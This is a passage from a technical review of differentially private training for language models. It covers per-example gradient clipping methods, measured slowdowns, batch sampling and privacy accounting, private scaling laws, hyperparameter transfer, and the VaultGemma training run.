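Adding squared lengths over layers works only if each layer has its own parameters. GPT-2 and many later language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, which is called weight tying. The matrix receives a gradient from each use, and the squared length of the two gradients' sum includes a cross-term that ghost clipping leaves out. If the two gradients are equal and each has length 1, their sum has length 2, but the formula gives 1.41. Software that ignores the cross-term could then leave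 clipped gradients up to 1.41 times as long as C, and the privacy guarantee would no longer hold.

In *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026) calculated the cross-term exactly, which raised the training time of DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, from 110 to 877 minutes. Giving the model two separate matrices worked better. Ghost clipping then reached the same accuracy with 4.7 GB of peak memory, down from 14.3 GB when storing per-example gradients. Separate matrices also raised accuracy on a sentiment task from 80.6% to 83.2% at ε = 3, but the batches had only 24 examples, so the gain may not carry over to the large batches that suit private training.

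Another shortcut is to give each layer its own clipping norm, so that the software can clip a layer's gradient as soon as it has calculated it. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the whole calculation for a layer in one operation inside the processor's small, fast on-chip memory. On GPT-2 Large with four sequences at a time, it ran at 84% of the speed of ordinary training, compared with 70% for book-keeping and 66% for ghost clipping. Opacus ran out of memory. The paper cites earlier work in which clipping by layer was about as accurate as clipping the whole gradient, but clipping by layer can change the gradient's direction as well as its length.

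### Estimating the lengths

Long sequences remain a problem for all the exact methods, because either p·d or S² is large. Researchers at Meta avoid both by estimating the lengths with random numbers. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, use the following procedure for each layer:

1. Draw a random matrix with p rows and k columns, where k is small, such as 32.
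2. Multiply the sequence's error signals (S × p) by it, which gives an S × k matrix.
3. Multiply the layer's inputs (d × S) by the result, which gives a d × k matrix.
4. Add up the squares of its entries.

The total, averaged over the random draws, equals the squared length of the gradient. A second backward pass on the weighted losses then follows, as in ghost clipping. The three small matrices hold about 460,000 numbers for a sequence of 4,096 tokens and the 8,192 × 2,048 layer, compared with 16.8 million for the gradient.

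Ullah and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, with sequences of 4,096 tokens. At k = 32, peak memory for the largest linear layer fell by 39%. Excluding the inputs and error signals, which all the methods must store, it fell by 99%. The estimate needed 98% fewer operations than the baseline for that layer and 92% fewer for the smallest one. These single-layer measurements don't show how much time or memory a full training run would save.

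Estimating a gradient's length complicates the privacy analysis, because an estimate that is too low leaves the clipped gradient longer than C, the limit that the noise is set to hide. By calculation, with k = 32 and a gradient that lies along one direction, the estimate is typically off by about 12%. If it is 12% too low, the clipped gradient has length 1.14C. Ullah and colleagues therefore treat the length of a clipped gradient as random, find the worst distribution that any gradient could produce, and average the attacker's error rates over it. The resulting guarantee holds for all gradients but needs slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7, σ rose by 7%, from 4.07 to 4.35.

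Using estimated lengths instead of exact ones hardly changed accuracy. On a news-classification task at ε = 2, models reached 95.6% with estimated lengths and 94.1% with exact ones. At ε = 0.7, they reached 64.3% and 67.1% respectively, but results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. The other tasks may be too easy to show a small loss. On question answering, for example, private and non-private models all scored about 61%.

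### Measured slowdowns

The table compares private training with ordinary training in the same framework. The slowdowns for McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, Wang, Wang and colleagues, and Bu and colleagues are calculated from their speeds.

| Source | Software and processor | Model | Times slower than ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues, 2023 | Book-keeping, A100 | GPT-2 Large, short texts | 1.2 |
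| Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, 2024 | Opacus, A100 | Vision Transformers | 2.6–3.2 |
| Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, 2024 | Opacus, A100 | Convolutional networks | 4–8 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | FlashDP, four A100s | Llama, 13 billion parameters | 1.1 |
| McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026 | JAX-Privacy, RTX 3060 | Transformers | 1.3–1.6 |
| McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026 | Opacus, RTX 3060 | Transformers | 1.6 |
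| McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026 | JAX-Privacy, RTX 3060 | Convolutional networks | 2.0–2.4 |
| McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026 | Opacus, RTX 3060 | Convolutional networks | 5.6–10.5 |

Bao and Bindschaedler report a much larger slowdown of 10 to 30 times per epoch, which they take from two earlier papers. Among these newer measurements, only Opacus on a convolutional network reaches the low end of that range.

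Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues timed each part of a training step to see where Opacus is slower. The processor handled the same number of images with and without differential privacy.

| Part of the step | Ordinary training | Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 81 ms | 102 ms |
| Backward pass | 164 ms | 681 ms |
| Clipping and adding up | none | 27 ms |
| Optimiser step | 38 ms | 100 ms |

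The backward pass accounts for about 83% of the extra time. Clipping takes little time once each example's gradient has been computed. In normal use, Opacus also has to process fewer examples at once. On a 40 GB A100, a vision Transformer with 87 million parameters could process 268 images at once in ordinary training, but only 35 with Opacus. Ghost clipping raised the limit to 257, and book-keeping raised it to 209.

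The computing time of a private step depends on the architecture because convolutional networks reuse each weight at many positions and wide layers have large gradients. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that widening a convolutional network slowed private training much more than deepening it.

Software can matter even more. On the same consumer graphics card and the same 10-million-parameter convolutional network, private training took 10.5 times as long as ordinary training with Opacus and 2.1 times as long with JAX-Privacy. The baseline also affects the ratio. In those tests, private Transformers in JAX trained about as fast as, or slightly faster than, non-private ones in PyTorch, so comparing across frameworks could make privacy appear to add no training time. Some of the older overhead came from inefficient code. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*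 found that certain Opacus operations wasted time and memory, and rewrote them before running its comparison.

The slowdown from privacy shrinks when training runs on many processors. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues spread training over 80 older V100 processors. Private training reached 69% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, and ordinary training reached 53%, so the slowdown was about a quarter smaller than on a single processor. The processors exchange gradients over a network after each step, and private training puts less load on the network because its steps are slower.

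### Is the overhead negligible?

In their scaling-law study, McKenna and colleagues count the compute of a private run as 6·M·B·S·T, the same as for an ordinary run, where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the sequence length and T the number of steps. They argue that modern compilers can spread per-example gradients over many processors without memory growing in proportion to B, and that the remaining extra computation is small. By calculation, clipping one example's gradient and adding it to the sum takes about four operations per parameter regardless of sequence length, while computing that gradient for 1,024 tokens takes about 6,100. The noise takes one random number per parameter per step, whatever the batch size.

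This is a good estimate of the number of operations but not of the time they take. Bu and colleagues report that book-keeping on GPT-2 needs only 3% more operations than ordinary training but ran about 20% slower. They attribute the slowdown to the way PyTorch lets outside code intervene in the backward pass. Wang, Wang and colleagues point to the time processors spend moving gradients between main memory and on-chip memory, which a count of operations leaves out.

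The *JAX-Privacy* paper, whose first author is also McKenna, measured slowdowns of 1.3 to 1.6 for Transformers with the kind of compiler that the scaling-law argument relies on. These results suggest that a private run could take up to about 60% longer than an ordinary one with the same number of operations. However, the tests used a 12 GB card and models of up to about 100 million parameters, so they are a weak guide to large clusters. A constant factor of this size would not change which model size and batch size are best for a given compute budget, but it would make the run more expensive. This slowdown is in addition to the compute needed for the large batches and many passes over the data that private training requires.

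### Random batches on real hardware

Most speed tests also leave out the slowdown from varying batch sizes. The standard privacy calculation assumes that the first step of DP-SGD draws records at random by Poisson sampling, which makes the batch size vary. With a million records and an average batch of 5,000, the batch size usually falls between about 4,860 and 5,140.

JAX compiles a training step into machine code for arrays of a fixed size, so it must recompile the step for each new batch size. In tests by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, recompiling slowed the simplest JAX version and made its speed erratic. Poisson sampling also requires the software to fetch arbitrary records at every step, which is slow if the dataset is too large for memory and the storage system is designed for sequential reads.

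Shuffling the data and cutting it into equal batches avoids both problems, which helps explain why many developers shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues write that this practice hardly affects accuracy but invalidates the guarantee. Under Poisson sampling, the draws at different steps are independent, so the accountant can analyse one step and combine the results. With shuffling, each record appears exactly once per epoch, so a record in one batch cannot be in any other batch in that epoch, and the calculation no longer applies.

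Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues warn that the real protection may be much weaker than the reported ε implies. They note that De and colleagues' code shuffled the data, so the true ε behind the 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be larger than 8. They add that neither the paper on book-keeping nor the one that extended ghost clipping to convolutional layers mentions Poisson sampling, and that the latter measured speed with a fixed batch size.

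Padding is the simplest fix. The software draws a true Poisson sample, splits it into pieces of equal size, and fills the last piece with dummy examples whose gradients it multiplies by zero, so the compiler has to handle only one size. If the average batch has 25,000 examples and each piece has 250, padding adds less than 1% to the computation. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' version of this was the fastest private method they tested, taking about 1.2 times as long as ordinary training in PyTorch. JAX-Privacy 1.0, announced in November 2025 (Balle and McKenna, *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*), includes tools for padding and for splitting batches.

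Truncated Poisson sampling also caps the batch size. If a draw exceeds the cap, the software drops the surplus records at random; if it falls short, the software pads it. The privacy accounting must allow for the rare steps in which adding one record pushes out another, and JAX-Privacy supports this calculation. In the example with an average batch of 5,000, a cap of 5,500 would require about 10% more computation than the average batch, and the chance of a given draw exceeding it would be less than one in ten billion.

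Balls-and-bins sampling is closer to shuffling. At the start of each epoch, the software assigns each record independently to a random batch. Each record still appears exactly once per epoch, so the software can prepare all the batches in one pass over the data instead of drawing a new sample at every step. Because the assignments are independent, an attacker who learns which batch contains one record learns nothing about where the others are. The batches still vary in size and need padding, and the scheme needs its own privacy calculation because a record in one batch cannot appear in any other batch that epoch.

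## Scaling laws for private language models

A private run takes 6·M·B·S·T compute, and a developer must decide how much of it to use for a larger model, larger batches or more steps. McKenna and colleagues worked out the best split for language models by measuring how the loss depends on the noise-to-batch ratio σ/B, then using privacy accounting to convert that ratio into ε.

### The training runs

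The study used BERT, a family of language models that Google introduced in 2018. BERT predicts hidden words in a passage from the context on both sides, while GPT-style models continue a text from left to right. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT from scratch at seven sizes, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters.

Every run in the main experiment used DP-Adam, normalised clipping, batches of 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, and up to 128,000 steps. The researchers trained at 18 values of σ/B, halving from 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) to 2⁻²³ (about 0.0000001), and also without noise. They tried three learning rates with noise, because the best rate falls slowly as the noise rises. That makes at most 378 noisy runs of four to ten hours each.

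They recorded the average training loss every 100 steps, so one run gives 1,280 measurements. Each is an estimate of the loss of a run that stopped at that point.

### From noise to ε

McKenna and colleagues did not aim for a particular ε in these runs. They assumed that ε, the data budget N and the batch size B affect the loss mainly through σ/B, so that a function of three quantities, L(M, T, σ/B), is enough to predict it. To find the best way to train under a given ε, N and compute budget, they proceed as follows:

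1. List the combinations of M, B and T that use exactly the compute budget.
2. For each one, use accounting software to find the smallest σ that satisfies ε, and divide it by B.
3. Look up L(M, T, σ/B).
4. Keep the combination with the lowest loss.

Suppose N = 10⁸, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, and one combination on the list has M = 1.3 × 10⁸, B = 2.2 × 10⁵ and T = 5.8 × 10⁴. The formula from Sander and colleagues gives σ of about 3.3, so σ/B is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 2⁻¹⁶, which is well inside the range of noise levels in the experiment. The study's predicted loss for this combination is 2.26, which means the model gives the hidden word a probability of about 1 in 10 on average.

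Getting this number did not require training with a batch of 220,000, and the same runs cover any ε and N. A law fitted directly to ε would hold for only one dataset size, because the noise that a given ε requires depends on N.

### Turning measurements into a function

The raw losses fluctuate by chance, so a longer run sometimes looks worse than a shorter one. McKenna and colleagues smoothed each curve with a rolling average over ten measurements, then applied isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve where loss never rises with more steps or falls with more noise. Keeping the lowest loss so far would also have produced a falling curve, but a single measurement that was low by chance would have pulled down every later value.

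For runs longer than 128,000 steps, they fitted L = E + a/T^α separately for each model size and noise level, using the measurements from step 16,000 onwards. They interpolated linearly between measured points on logarithmic scales of model size M, steps T and noise level σ/B. The resulting function works for any number of steps, but only for model sizes and noise levels inside the measured range.

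They also tried to write the law as a single formula like the one that Hoffmann and colleagues used without privacy. With n for the number of examples processed, the simplest extension adds a term for noise:

L = E + a/M^α + b/n^β + c·(σ/B)^γ

This formula fitted the low losses well and the high ones badly. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise rises, while the formula's noise term is a straight line on such a plot. An S-shape makes sense. When there is hardly any noise, halving it changes little, and when there is so much that the model learns almost nothing, adding more does little further harm. McKenna and colleagues therefore replaced σ/B with

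s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = (log(σ/B) + 8)/1.6

If the logarithm is natural, s is 0.92 at the highest noise level in the study, 0.13 in the example above and 0.007 at the lowest. The revised formula is

L = E + a/M^α + b/n^β + c·s^γ/M^α₂

with fitted exponents α = 0.47, β = 0.12, γ = 0.95 and α₂ = −0.07. Because α₂ is negative, the penalty for noise grows with model size, but only as M^0.07. A model with 100 times as many parameters pays about 1.4 times the penalty at the same σ/B. If the penalty followed the length of the noise vector, √M, it would be ten times as large. This is evidence from language models trained from scratch that most of the added noise does little harm, although the exponent comes from one fit and could change with the form of the equation.

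McKenna and colleagues call the S-shaped transformation unprincipled and use the interpolated function for their main results. The two versions largely agree. In both, the best model size grows more slowly with compute when there is more noise.

### Smaller models, many more tokens

With 10²² FLOPs and N = 10⁸, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters. The non-private rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10¹⁰ parameters for the same compute. A developer training with differential privacy should therefore train a model about a hundredth of the size and use the remaining compute for larger batches.

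For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio of tokens to parameters was usually between 1,000 and 100,000. This ratio rises with the compute budget, most steeply when ε is small, but stays roughly constant without privacy. At fixed compute, the number of parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of the ratio, so a model with 1,000 tokens per parameter is about 7 times smaller than under the non-private rule, and one with 100,000 is about 70 times smaller. McKenna and colleagues summarise the range as 10 to 50 times smaller.

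Part of this gap may come from the experimental setup. When McKenna and colleagues trained without noise, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew together, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. The best number of tokens per parameter was still above 20, which McKenna and colleagues attribute to using a batch size of 1,024, far above the critical batch size. The figure of 10¹⁰ parameters comes from the earlier non-private law, and the largest model in these runs was less than a tenth of that size.

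Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio was closer to its value at ε = 1 than to its non-private value. This is probably because ε rises so steeply as σ shrinks that even a huge ε requires some noise. For example, if ε = 1,000 allowed σ = 0.2, a batch of 1,000 would still have σ/B = 0.0002, near the middle of the S-shaped curve. Relaxing the privacy target is therefore a poor substitute for a larger batch.

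McKenna and colleagues measured the effect of a bad configuration by comparing three that each use 10¹⁹ FLOPs with N = 10⁷. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Parameters | Steps T | Batch size B | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 | 15 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 | 990 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 | 80,000 |

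BertLarge is close to what the non-private rule recommends, and it performed very badly at most values of ε. A privacy specialist who knows the value of large batches might choose BertTiny. For reasonable values of ε, the best configuration with 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs matched the best of the three using a fifth of the compute. The reduction in compute relative to BertLarge was more than 100-fold, though the paper does not plot that comparison. All of these comparisons rely on predicted losses, since the runs used to fit the law had batches of 1,024.

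No single configuration was best at every ε, so a study that fixes its settings and varies only ε will understate how well private training can perform. Rehn and colleagues found the same when fine-tuning image models: the best batch size and clipping norm changed with the privacy budget, the pretrained model and the available compute. Fixing them hurt performance most on difficult examples and on classes with many of them.

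Many combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps came within 1% of the lowest loss, so the exact optimum matters less than its rough location. McKenna and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest model among these combinations because it takes less compute to run. The best number of steps was often around 10,000, and the best batch size was between 10,000 and 100,000. Batch size had the largest effect on loss of the three settings.

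Batch size also matters in non-private training. Schaipp fitted a non-private law with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and found that the best batch size, in tokens, grows roughly as the total number of tokens to the power 0.57. If that law held for the 6.5 trillion tokens in the N = 10⁸, ε = 1 example, the best non-private batch would be about 23,000 sequences, less than a ninth of the private batch.

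### The saturating compute budget

Without privacy, more compute keeps lowering the loss as long as there is new text to train on. With ε and N fixed, McKenna and colleagues found that extra compute hardly helps beyond a point called the saturating compute budget. The table gives some of their results. The last column, B·T/N, is the number of passes over the data.

| N | ε | Saturating compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Parameters M | Steps T | Batch size B | Tokens per parameter | Passes |
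|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 7.28 | 4.6 million | 1,800 | 510 | 100 | 9 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.89 | 4.6 million | 2,500 | 8,200 | 2,300 | 21 |
| 10⁶ | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.82 | 49 million | 12,000 | 190,000 | 22,000 | 2,300 |
| 10⁷ | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 23,000 | 75 |
| 10⁷ | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 26,000 | 240 |
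| 10⁷ | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 67,000 | 4,300 |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 49,000 | 130 |
| 10⁸ | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 67,000 | 430 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.36 | 330 million | 94,000 | 880,000 | 130,000 | 83 |
| 10⁹ | 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.23 | 330 million | 110,000 | 880,000 | 150,000 | 97 |
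| 10⁹ | 64 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.20 | 330 million | 110,000 | 1,100,000 | 180,000 | 120 |

The row for N = 10⁸ and ε = 1 is the example from above, and its compute can be checked directly:

6 × (1.3 × 10⁸) × (2.2 × 10⁵) × 512 × (5.8 × 10⁴) ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs

According to Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, a non-private model with a billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations to train. The private model has about an eighth as many parameters but takes about 40 times as much compute.

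For the same N and ε, the main text of the paper puts saturation at 10²⁰ FLOPs or somewhat more, with a model of 114 million parameters. The model size roughly agrees with the table, but the compute is about 50 times smaller. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a model of that size could process only about 1,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 49,000 in the table. The paper doesn't define when the loss has stopped improving, and because the curve flattens gradually, a looser definition would put saturation earlier. The saturating budgets are therefore better evidence of how the limit grows with N and ε than of its exact value.

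The formula from Sander and colleagues explains why a limit exists. When σ is above about 2, solving it for the noise-to-batch ratio gives

σ/B ≈ √T/(√2·η·N)

where η is their signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on ε and δ. The batch size has dropped out, so once σ is above 2 a larger batch hardly helps. More steps raise σ/B, and a larger model runs into the limits of what the noisy gradients can teach it. Only more data or a larger ε lowers the floor.

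The formula gives σ between 2.2 and 4.7 for the rows of the full table where the model size is not at either extreme. Sander and colleagues recommend a σ of 2 to 4 for image models, for separate reasons.

The formula also predicts that more data can make up for a smaller ε, because the floor depends on N and ε only through η·N. With δ = 10⁻⁸, η is 0.44 at ε = 4 and 4.8 at ε = 64, so raising ε from 4 to 64 should lower the floor about as much as collecting 11 times the data. The fitted results agree closely, with a saturated loss of 2.82 for a million sequences at ε = 64 and 2.81 for ten million at ε = 4, and the two configurations are almost the same. With ten times more data in each case, both losses are 1.66. A developer with ten times as many records can therefore move from ε = 64, a nearly worthless guarantee, to ε = 4, a moderate one, at about the same loss.

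For large datasets, the table may understate the best model size and the saturating compute budget. From N = 10⁸ and ε = 4 onwards, every row has 330 million parameters, about the size of BertLarge (335 million), and the compute stays close to 10²³ FLOPs. The paper lists seven models but describes a grid of six sizes, so the largest may be missing from the fit. If so, the search could not have returned anything larger than BertLarge. At the other end of the table, 4.6 million parameters is about the size of BertTiny.

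In their conclusion, McKenna and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a billion-parameter model well with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and about 10²³ FLOPs. That model is three times the size listed in the table for N = 10⁹, and larger than any they trained. For comparison, they cite a non-private scaling law under which two billion examples would suit a model of about 20 billion parameters.

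### Raising the budgets together

Some of the study's findings follow from privacy accounting alone, without any language model. McKenna and colleagues fixed T at 16,000 and calculated how much σ/B falls when a developer doubles ε, N or B. Repeatedly doubling one of the three while the others stay fixed reduces σ/B by less each time, but doubling B together with either N or ε reduces it steadily.

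For N = 10⁷ and ε = 1, the formula above gives a floor for σ/B of about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, and σ reaches 2 at a batch size of about 26,000. Larger batches hardly reduce the noise any further. Doubling N while keeping B at 26,000 halves the floor, but reaching it would require σ = 1, where ε is already higher than the simple formula predicts, so part of the gain is lost. If both N and B double, the sampling rate q = B/N does not change, so the same σ gives the same ε and σ/B falls by exactly half.

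With compute fixed, adding data and raising ε eventually stop helping. The batch is then so small relative to the dataset that σ is already low and falls only slowly. An organisation that collects more user data but keeps the same hardware may therefore see little improvement. According to the paper, the batch size at which returns start to diminish grows roughly in proportion to N·√(ε/T).

These calculations apply to any model trained with DP-SGD, including image models. They give the amount of noise that remains in each update, but not how much that noise harms a particular model. Nominally equal privacy budgets can also leave records unequally exposed to attack, as McKenna and colleagues note in an appendix.

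### How well the assumptions hold

The predictions are weakest for training that repeats data. The longest runs processed 131 million sequences, slightly less than one pass over the dataset, but the configurations in the table above make between 9 and 4,300 passes. A model learns less from repeated text and can overfit to it, so losses measured within one pass do not show what happens after hundreds. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their results better fit a setting in which N counts people, each person supplies an endless stream of new text, and the guarantee covers everything from one person instead of one sequence. Few real datasets have that much text per person. For a fixed set of documents, the predictions are probably too optimistic, most of all where ε is large and the number of passes is highest.

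The paper reports a dataset of about 3.3 billion words, which would be only about 25 words for each of the 131 million sequences. Either most of each sequence's 512 positions were padding or the dataset contained the same text several times. If most were padding, the counts of tokens per parameter include many positions with no text.

Some of the measured losses are also too high. The learning rate fell tenfold over 128,000 steps, so it had barely dropped when the loss at step 10,000 was recorded. A run planned for 10,000 steps would lower it sooner and probably produce a better model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) revised the law using separate runs for each number of steps and a fitted learning rate, and predicted its model's final loss to within 1%.

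McKenna and colleagues tested the central assumption that σ/B matters and the physical batch size does not. They trained BertTiny for 128,000 steps with batches of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 at three fixed values of σ/B. At the lowest noise level, 2⁻²⁰, larger batches did better, though the largest two barely differed. They expected this because a larger batch has less sampling error. But at 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻¹⁰, smaller batches did better. The table gives the final models' results at 2⁻¹⁵ on a million sequences from the training set.

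| Physical batch size | Loss | Hidden words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.59 | 43.6% |
| 512 | 3.97 | 37.3% |
| 2,048 | 4.01 | 37.6% |
| 8,192 | 4.06 | 36.7% |

The researchers have no good explanation for the effect, but they ruled out several. Tuning the learning rate for each batch size did not remove it. Small batches were also better on text the models had already seen, so the cause is not better generalisation. The effect appeared in BertLarge too, but only at the highest noise level. It also appeared in a separate code base with a GPT-style model of 30 million parameters, which makes a software bug unlikely.

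Sander and colleagues had seen a similar advantage for small batches on ImageNet. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) found that the advantage persists when training adds noise but does not clip, so clipping is not the cause. The paper also showed that, in two simple kinds of linear model, the added noise strengthens small-batch training's tendency to settle on particular solutions. This fits the finding that the advantage grows with the noise, but linear models are very different from language models.

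This seems to matter little for the scaling law. The effect is large between batches of 128 and 512 but slight between 2,048 and 8,192, where the loss differs by about 1%. The simulations used a batch of 1,024, far smaller than the recommended batches, so the law may be slightly too optimistic about those. McKenna and colleagues had expected it to be too pessimistic.

The numbers may also not carry over to other settings, because the study used one dataset, one model family and one optimiser. The sequence length was always 512 tokens, although shorter sequences would free compute for larger batches but give the model less context. The study did not address fine-tuning a model already trained on public text, which is a separate problem. Results for another optimiser could differ, since *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* found that the best optimiser for its language model changed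 with the batch size. DP-Muon had the lowest loss up to a batch of 256, DP-Adam from 512 to 2,048, and a third method, Scion, from 4,096 up.

The same language model provides a rough independent check on how to allocate compute. It had 30 million parameters and trained on 586,000 sequences at ε = 8, using the non-private ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For a million sequences, McKenna and colleagues recommend a model of 17 to 19 million parameters and from 4,100 tokens per parameter at ε = 4 to 19,000 at ε = 16. The run therefore used a small fraction of the compute recommended under their law, which would predict the high private loss described earlier. The two studies' losses are not comparable because their models had different tasks.

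### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A scaling law gives M, B and T, but a developer also needs a learning rate, and searching for one on the full-size model takes a lot of compute. In ordinary training, maximal update parametrisation (μP) avoids this search by setting the initial weights and each layer's learning rate so that one update changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. The best learning rate for a narrow model then also works for a wide one.

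Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, showed why μP fails when privacy noise dominates the update. μP measures an update by its spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. Clipping limits this for a gradient regardless of the layer's width. The noise is a random matrix, and its spectral norm grows with width. For a layer with n₁ inputs and n₂ outputs, it is about

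(σ/B)·(√n₁ + √n₂)

In a five-layer network trained with batches of 125, the measured update norm in the first hidden layer doubled from 0.51 at width 256 to 1.03 at width 1,024, as the formula predicts for a fourfold increase in width. If μP holds the size of the whole update constant, it mostly holds the noise constant, and the signal shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Changing the learning rate cannot improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because it scales both equally.

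Their method, DP-μP, therefore gives the small model extra noise, so that each of its layers has the same ratio of noise to signal as in the large one. The input and output layers need separate treatment because their outer dimensions do not grow with the model. The method adjusts how much of the total clipping norm each layer receives. A worked example in the paper transfers settings from a network of width 128 to one of width 8,192, with ε = 2, batches of 500 and ten epochs on CIFAR-10:

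1. The accountant gives σ of about 1.02 for the large model.
2. Matching the ratios gives σ of about 6.9 for the small one.
3. The developer searches for the best learning rate on the small model. Suppose it is 1.
4. The conversion formula turns this into 25.3 for the large model's input layer, 0.86 for its three hidden layers and 0.13 for its output layer.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for DP-SGD with standard settings fell almost sixfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With DP-μP, it changed by a factor of 1.6. At the largest width, the model with transferred settings reached 41.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a standard model tuned directly at that width. Both figures are low because the plain network has no convolutional layers, so the test is evidence only that learning rates transfer across widths.

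The language-model test trained GPT-2 networks to predict a small collection of Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The learning rates ranked in the same order at 76, 227 and 788 million parameters. Searching on the smallest model cut the compute per trial by 90% and the time from about 30 minutes to 11. The comparison covers only training loss, and the text is far smaller than the datasets that private pretraining needs.

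Learning rates transfer across batch sizes by the same reasoning as the scaling law. Wang, Bu and Zhang held the number of steps fixed and raised σ in proportion to B, so σ/B stayed constant. The loss curves for different batch sizes lined up for both image networks. This supports the assumption of McKenna and colleagues in a setting where their own ablation had cast some doubt on it. A learning rate may not transfer when σ/B changes. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* kept the number of epochs fixed instead, so σ/B changed with the batch size. The best learning rate for DP-Muon rose from 0.05 at batch sizes up to 512 to 0.2 at 8,192 and above, while the best rate for DP-Adam stayed between 0.001 and 0.003.

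The stated ε = 2 covers only the final run, as is usual. Searching on private data adds to it, but the extra noise in the small model makes the addition smaller than it would be at the large model's noise level. By the formula of Sander and colleagues, one trial in the worked example, with σ = 6.9, has an ε of about 0.22, and ten trials together have an ε of about 0.7, which is still noticeable against a budget of 2.

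DP-μP does not yet cover depth. Noise builds up from layer to layer, and Wang, Bu and Zhang do not know whether any rule could correct for it. The theory also assumes that the noise is much larger than the signal in each layer, which describes small-batch training better than the large-batch runs that McKenna and colleagues recommend. For the example with N = 10⁸ and ε = 1, in a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the spectral norm of the noise is about 0.001 times the clipping norm, probably well below that of the gradient. With batches that large, the paper's rules reduce to those for clipping without noise. Wang, Bu and Zhang leave the range in between, where signal and noise are similar in size, to future work.

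## VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter test

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model pretrained with differential privacy. Google chose the training settings using a revised version of the private scaling law, so the run tested that law at full scale. Nobody appears to have published a larger privately pretrained language model since, though a company may have trained one without announcing it. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. In November, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used it as the privately pretrained model in a comparison of four small models.

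According to *VaultGemma*, Google applied differential privacy during pretraining rather than waiting until fine-tuning because a model can memorise sensitive text during pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not erase it.

### The training run

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters M | about 1 billion |
| Sequence length S | 1,024 tokens |
| Privacy budget | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence |
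| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Average batch B | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps T | 100,000 |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPUs (Google's own machine-learning chips) |

Each chip processed four sequences at a time and did this 64 times before every update, so 2,048 chips had room for 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per step, 1.2% more than the average draw. A count of 2,048 fits the batch size, although the technical report also describes the chips as a 2 × 16 × 16 arrangement, which would be only 512.

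The size of a random draw has a standard deviation of about 720 sequences, so the 6,299 spare places equal almost nine standard deviations. Truncated Poisson sampling therefore practically never had to discard a record. Google drew the samples during training, and the data arrived about as fast as in an ordinary pipeline.

Each of the 64 rounds added a share of the noise. Each share should have one eighth of the full standard deviation, because the variances of independent noise add up and 64 × (1/8)² = 1.

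Each chip computed four complete per-example gradients at a time, which together take about 16 GB at 32 bits per number. VaultGemma uses weight tying, which causes a problem for ghost clipping that computing whole gradients avoids.

Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to free compute for larger batches. As a result, the model accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, compared with 32,000 for Gemma 3 1B, Google's non-private model of the same size.

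The value of δ is looser than usual because the dataset has about 12.7 billion sequences, which makes δ·N about 1.4 instead of well below 1. This matters less for DP-SGD than for methods whose guarantee can fail abruptly.

### Tokens and compute

The cost of the run follows from the settings:

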